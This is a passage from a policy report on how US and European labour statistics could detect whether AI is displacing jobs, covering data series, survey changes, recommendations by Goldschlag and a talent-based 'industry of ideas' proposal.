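The last four columns of the table show whether a reader could tell from the published figures that work had moved to a contractor, that it had moved back, that an employer had received a new industry code, or that workers' tasks had changed.

| Series | Unit coded | Delay | Detail | Main breaks | Outsourcing | Insourcing | Recoding | Task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
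| Monthly payroll survey | Establishment | About a week | Industry, state | New code lists | No | No | No | No |
| Quarterly census of employment | Establishment | About five months | Six-digit industry by county | New codes each first quarter | No | No | Partly | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Establishment | Three or four months after the year ends | Occupation by industry and area | Frequent changes of method | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
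| Current Population Survey (households) | Worker's main job | About a week | Age, education, occupation | New code lists in 2020 | Partly | Partly | Not affected | No |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firm | Under a month | Sector, state, size | New wording in 2025 and 2026 | No | No | No | Partly |
| Annual Business Survey | Firm | About two years | Industry, size, reasons for using AI | AI questions only in some years | No | No | No | Partly |
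| Supply and use tables | Establishment | Nine months or more | Purchases by industry and product | Periodic rebuilding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Establishment | About nine months | Industry, county, age, hires, departures | State code changes | In the underlying records | In the underlying records | In the underlying records | No |

Changes in employers' industry codes don't affect the household survey, because its interviewers ask workers what their employer does. The survey's weakness is its small sample. A sample of 60,000 workers in an economy with 160 million would include about 38 people from a group of 100,000, such as the youngest programmers. A 10% fall in the group's employment would reduce that number by about four.

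The occupation and wage survey can help distinguish outsourcing from recoding, because recoding moves all of a site's jobs to another industry at once. If finance loses 100 customer service representatives and nobody else, while business support gains 100, outsourcing is the more likely explanation. If 30 programmers, 15 lawyers and a few cooks move with them, a site has probably received a new code. The test works only for large changes. Each year's estimates draw on three years of responses, so a sudden shift shows up gradually.

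The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from linked employer-employee records, which the Census Bureau builds from the wage reports that employers file with their states. The records show each worker's successive employers, so a researcher with access to them can see where people go when they change jobs.

| What happens to 100 clerks between two quarters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most appear together on one contractor's payroll | Outsourcing |
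| Most move together from a contractor to its client | Insourcing |
| All stay with the same employer, whose code changes | Recoding |
| They scatter among many employers or leave the records | Job loss |

The economists Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder used this method on German social security records and found that pay in outsourced jobs fell by roughly 10% to 15%. The method cannot detect a client that ends a contract and uses AI for the work instead of hiring. Only the supply and use tables could show that, as a fall in the client's purchases.

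Changes in tasks appear only in surveys that ask about them. In the latest AI supplement to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 44% of firms using AI said it supported workers' tasks, 10% said it replaced tasks and 11% said it created them, as Goldschlag reports. Of the firms that automated tasks, 71% said they had automated a small number. The Census Bureau also surveyed workers in March 2026 and found that about 55% had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, most often to search for information (37%) or to write (32%), according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). These surveys don't show what happened to the workers' jobs afterwards.

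### How the European series differ

Europe's main annual business tables classify whole enterprises, so they can miss a move between two sites of one firm that American figures would show. The EU's household survey records occupations every quarter, but the EU-wide survey of pay by occupation and industry runs only every four years. Member states have up to three years to deliver their supply and use tables. The change to the new NACE will also interrupt many of these series while firms are adopting AI.

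The EU's annual survey of technology in firms includes questions on AI but covers only firms with at least ten staff, so its adoption rate is not comparable with the American rate, which includes the smallest employers.

Some countries have better wage records than the United States. French employers report each employee's occupation in their payroll declarations, so the records can show when a worker changes employer but stays in the same occupation.

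### Early warning of job loss

Weekly claims for unemployment benefit are available first but give little detail about the jobs people lost. The monthly payroll survey is more useful for narrow industries that do one kind of work. A fall in call-centre employment is a fairly clear signal, while a fall in finance employment could involve clerks, lawyers or a change in firms' industry codes.

AI may also reduce hiring before it causes layoffs, as the French figures suggest, and total employment can hide the drop in hiring for some time. Goldschlag recommends a faster source, the National Directory of New Hires, which also contains unemployment claims. American employers must report each new hire to a state directory within 20 days, and the states pass the records to the national directory at least twice a month. Joining the national directory to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators would give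 much earlier figures for hires by industry and place. Without data on occupations, though, the figures would still not show whether an insurer had stopped hiring clerks or lawyers.

### Shifts between sectors

The quarterly census is the best count of jobs by sector because it covers nearly every payroll job. Before treating a shift as real, a reader should check whether it happened in a first quarter, whether occupation totals changed too, and whether the shrinking industry bought more services. Recent figures can change after publication. BEA used revised census figures for every year from 2021 to 2024 in its latest annual update of the national accounts.

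The check on purchases is slow. The production account that Highfill and Samuels used did not cover 2024 until BEA (2026) released new figures on 27 April 2026, almost 16 months after the year ended.

The annual tables are also partly extrapolations. The Census Bureau's *60-Day Notice Comments Received* reproduces a letter in which BEA explains that it builds detailed tables for benchmark years and uses annual data on businesses' expenses to extend them to later years. If insurers start buying AI instead of call-centre services, the tables between benchmarks will show the change only if the annual survey covers those expenses.

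### Spending on AI

That survey is the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older Census Bureau surveys starting with the 2023 survey year. It is also slow. The Census Bureau's *A More Timely, Comprehensive Look at the Economy* (2026) announced the first main release in February 2026, and by the middle of that year only 2023 figures were available.

In August 2025 the bureau proposed to drop several questions from the 2025 survey, including one on capital spending on software, to save businesses time. In its letter, BEA encouraged the bureau to keep the questions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also objected, and its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) proposed a single question covering all software, whether bought or built in-house, and another on AI.

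The Census Bureau accepted only part of this advice. In *Supporting Statement A*, its request to the Office of Management and Budget, it kept the cut and announced that the survey would measure AI spending in dollars for the first time. *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES* lists one new question, on AI technology expenses, for a very wide range of industries.

The Office of Management and Budget had approved the survey by the end of March 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026), and collection began on 30 March. The cut therefore appears to have gone ahead. The bureau expects to publish the results, including the first AI spending figures, in May 2027.

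Losing the software question makes the new AI figure harder to interpret. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million on software in 2025, of which $2 million is for AI. Its suppliers then add AI features to all their products, and in 2026 it reports $5 million of AI spending for much the same programs. Without a software total to show that only the label had changed, the insurer's AI spending appears to have more than doubled.

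The damage is limited because the bureau's list of changes does not remove data on software that businesses record as a running cost, which should include many AI subscriptions. BEA's letter lists this item among the data it uses, but does not list capital spending on software. The gap will be widest for AI that companies build themselves or buy as a long-term asset, where BEA already relies heavily on indirect estimates.

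Other changes to the survey also affect the study of outsourcing and AI:

- The bureau dropped a question on whether companies use professional employer organisations, which can move a firm's staff to another industry on paper.
- It dropped research spending because a separate survey covered it. That survey is also ending, and its content is moving to the Annual Business Survey with altered questions, according to The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026).
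- It extended product questions from manufacturing to every industry in the survey. The form lists five products per industry, chosen from past data, with space to write in two more, so a company selling a new AI service may have to write it in.
- The 2025 survey uses the 2022 industry codes and a new sample. Its results will appear after the 2027 codes are due.

The survey costs the government $31 million a year and takes 358,750 businesses an average of two and a quarter hours each. The bureau values their time at about $43 an hour, so a software question that took each business five minutes would cost them about $1.3 million in total. That seems a reasonable price for making the first official AI spending figures easier to interpret.

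### Was AI the cause?

Asking firms is the simplest way to attribute a change in jobs to AI. In the 2023 Annual Business Survey, the most common answer from firms that had adopted AI was that their number of workers had not changed overall between 2020 and 2022, according to the Census Bureau (2025). Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable the longer a firm uses AI. For example, an insurer that adopts a chatbot, redesigns its claims process and then closes an office cannot easily say which of these changes caused the job losses.

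Matching firms' answers about AI use to the records of their employees, as Goldschlag recommends, would allow a better test. A researcher could compare hiring at insurers that adopted AI with hiring at similar insurers that did not, before and after adoption, and check whether departing clerks had moved together to a contractor. Adopters may still differ from other firms in ways the records don't show, such as having new management.

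The match would be easier with the Annual Business Survey, which covers hundreds of thousands of firms, than with the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The second survey goes to panels of about 200,000 firms, and only 10% to 15% reply. Even in that survey's published state tables, the bureau withholds about 28% of the figures to protect confidentiality.

AI developers have the best information on AI use, but they cannot easily link it to industries. A developer may know that a retailer bought a subscription without knowing whether its shops, warehouse or head office uses it, and each can have a different industry code. Goldschlag therefore favours agreements under which agencies match developers' customer lists to their own confidential records. That would measure purchases directly but miss companies that use AI through other software.

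### Adding occupation to wage records

The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, published Goldschlag's 11 recommendations in June 2026. The most important one for separating outsourcing from automation is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The records already show who left an insurer and where they went. Adding occupations would also show whether those people worked as clerks at the insurer and whether they still work as clerks.

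Goldschlag describes two ways to do this. In one, agencies could match wage records to the occupations people write on their income tax returns. Census Bureau and tax researchers have already built a large database of this kind. Employers would have no extra work, but a return gives only one description for the year, so it may not capture a clerk's change of occupation in June.

The other way is for states to collect occupations in employers' quarterly wage reports, as Washington state has begun to do. This would record changes within the year, but every employer would have to classify its staff, and the states would have to agree on a standard. Goldschlag gives no cost for either method. Taking occupations from tax returns looks like the better way to start because agencies that already hold the data would do most of the work, but employer reports are the better long-term source.

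A state that starts collecting occupations in 2027 would have to convert its figures almost immediately, because the United States is revising its list of occupations. The American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts in January 2025 to discuss how to measure AI. Its summary of the session, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives 2028 as the expected date for the new list, a year after the new industry codes. The summary also notes that no current occupation code specifically refers to AI, and urges researchers to suggest changes to the occupation and industry lists.

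### Questions that stay the same

Estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to Goldschlag. Much of the difference comes from who answers the survey and what counts as using AI. Goldschlag wants the Annual Business Survey to ask a fixed set of AI questions every year, along with others that can change, and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey to run its longer AI supplement annually.

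Adding AI questions to the Annual Business Survey would have a modest cost for businesses. The survey has 230,000 respondents, who take an average of 1 hour 17 minutes each (Federal Register, 2026). At $43 an hour, ten more minutes of questions would cost businesses about $1.7 million a year. Agencies would also have to process the answers, and participants in the AEA session worried that federal budget cuts could threaten the existing questions.

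Keeping the same question forever would not work either. According to the AEA summary, all businesses may soon say they use AI, and a yes-or-no answer would then be nearly useless. By the end of 2000, for example, 89% of American businesses with at least 100 employees made basic use of the internet, but only 13% made more advanced use of it, such as selling online. A yes-or-no question about internet use would have missed most of the differences between these firms.

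The summary suggests asking whether a firm built its AI, hired outside experts to supply it, or bought products that contain it. The answers would help show whether an industry's purchases were likely to rise. The summary also advises agencies to avoid naming particular technologies, because the names date quickly.

When the wording of a survey question has to change, an agency can ask half of a panel the old question and the other half the new one. If 10% say yes to the old question and 17% to the new one, analysts know that the wording accounts for the difference. The ratio of the new figure to the old may differ by sector, so it would be a rough guide for adjusting earlier figures.

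Participants in the AEA session also weighed fast surveys against detailed ones. Results within a month are valuable for tracking adoption. The summary concludes that detail is worth the wait when measuring effects on productivity and jobs, which may take years to appear.

### Bills before Congress

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market. According to Goldschlag, two proposals in Congress support better measurement: the AI Workforce PREPARE Act from Senator Jim Banks, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both aim to bring the work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub.

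A hub could coordinate the agencies, but most of Goldschlag's recommendations depend more on data access and on money to process the data. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Senators from both parties have also asked the agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that firms attribute to AI. Goldschlag would add such questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers. This would measure the size of the effect, whereas current surveys mostly show only whether a firm gained or lost staff. But a contractor that loses a client may not know that the client replaced it with AI, and would report the layoffs as lost business. The count would therefore miss some of the jobs that firms had already outsourced.

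Goldschlag opposes the senators' proposal to add occupations to the same survey. Wage records cover far more workers, and using them would spare employers another set of questions.

### Industries of ideas

A more radical reform would change what defines an industry. The economist Julia Lane, who helped to create the Census Bureau's linked records, has proposed tracking AI as an "industry of ideas". The reasoning is that new knowledge spreads largely through the people who have it, so their movements can show where a technology is in use before the industry codes do. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

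1. Use universities' records of research grants to identify the people who worked on AI projects, including students.
2. Match those people to wage records to find their later employers.
3. Group the employers that hire many of them, whatever their industry codes.
4. Follow jobs and pay at those employers.

This could find AI work that the present codes hide, such as a team of AI specialists at an insurer. It would also use records that already exist. Suppose an agency counted any employer where at least 2% of staff had trained in AI research:

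| Invented employer | Staff | Trained in AI research | Industry code | In the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 500 | 150 | Software publishing | Yes |
| Insurer building its own AI | 1,000 | 20 | Insurance | Yes |
| Call-centre contractor replacing 100 clerks with bought AI | 300 | 0 | Business support | No |

The contractor has the largest job losses but falls outside the group because it bought AI and hired no specialists. The AEA summary makes a similar point about measures of AI use based on job advertisements, which track companies that build AI. The grant records also cover only some of the people with the relevant skills, since others trained abroad or at companies.

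The group would be less stable than an ordinary industry. If the insurer hires 100 more claims staff, its share of AI-trained workers falls to 1.8% and it drops out of the group, though it keeps its insurance code. The group's recorded employment then falls by 1,000, although nobody has lost a job. Changes to the code list, like the one in 1997, cause breaks in the figures only occasionally, but a definition based on hiring could cause smaller breaks every year.

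GDP by industry also requires each establishment to belong to exactly one industry. If the insurer were classified under both insurance and AI, its value added would be counted twice. If it were moved to AI, the insurance figures would omit a business that still sells insurance.

These problems are serious objections to replacing NAICS but matter much less if the talent-based group is an additional label. The insurer would keep its insurance code and also carry a label for AI hiring. An agency could fix the list of labelled employers in a starting year and follow them whether or not they later met the threshold. It could then publish a new list every few years, with an overlap. Census Bureau economists have already tested a similar label for new businesses. They identified likely AI start-ups from the descriptions founders write when they apply for an employer number.
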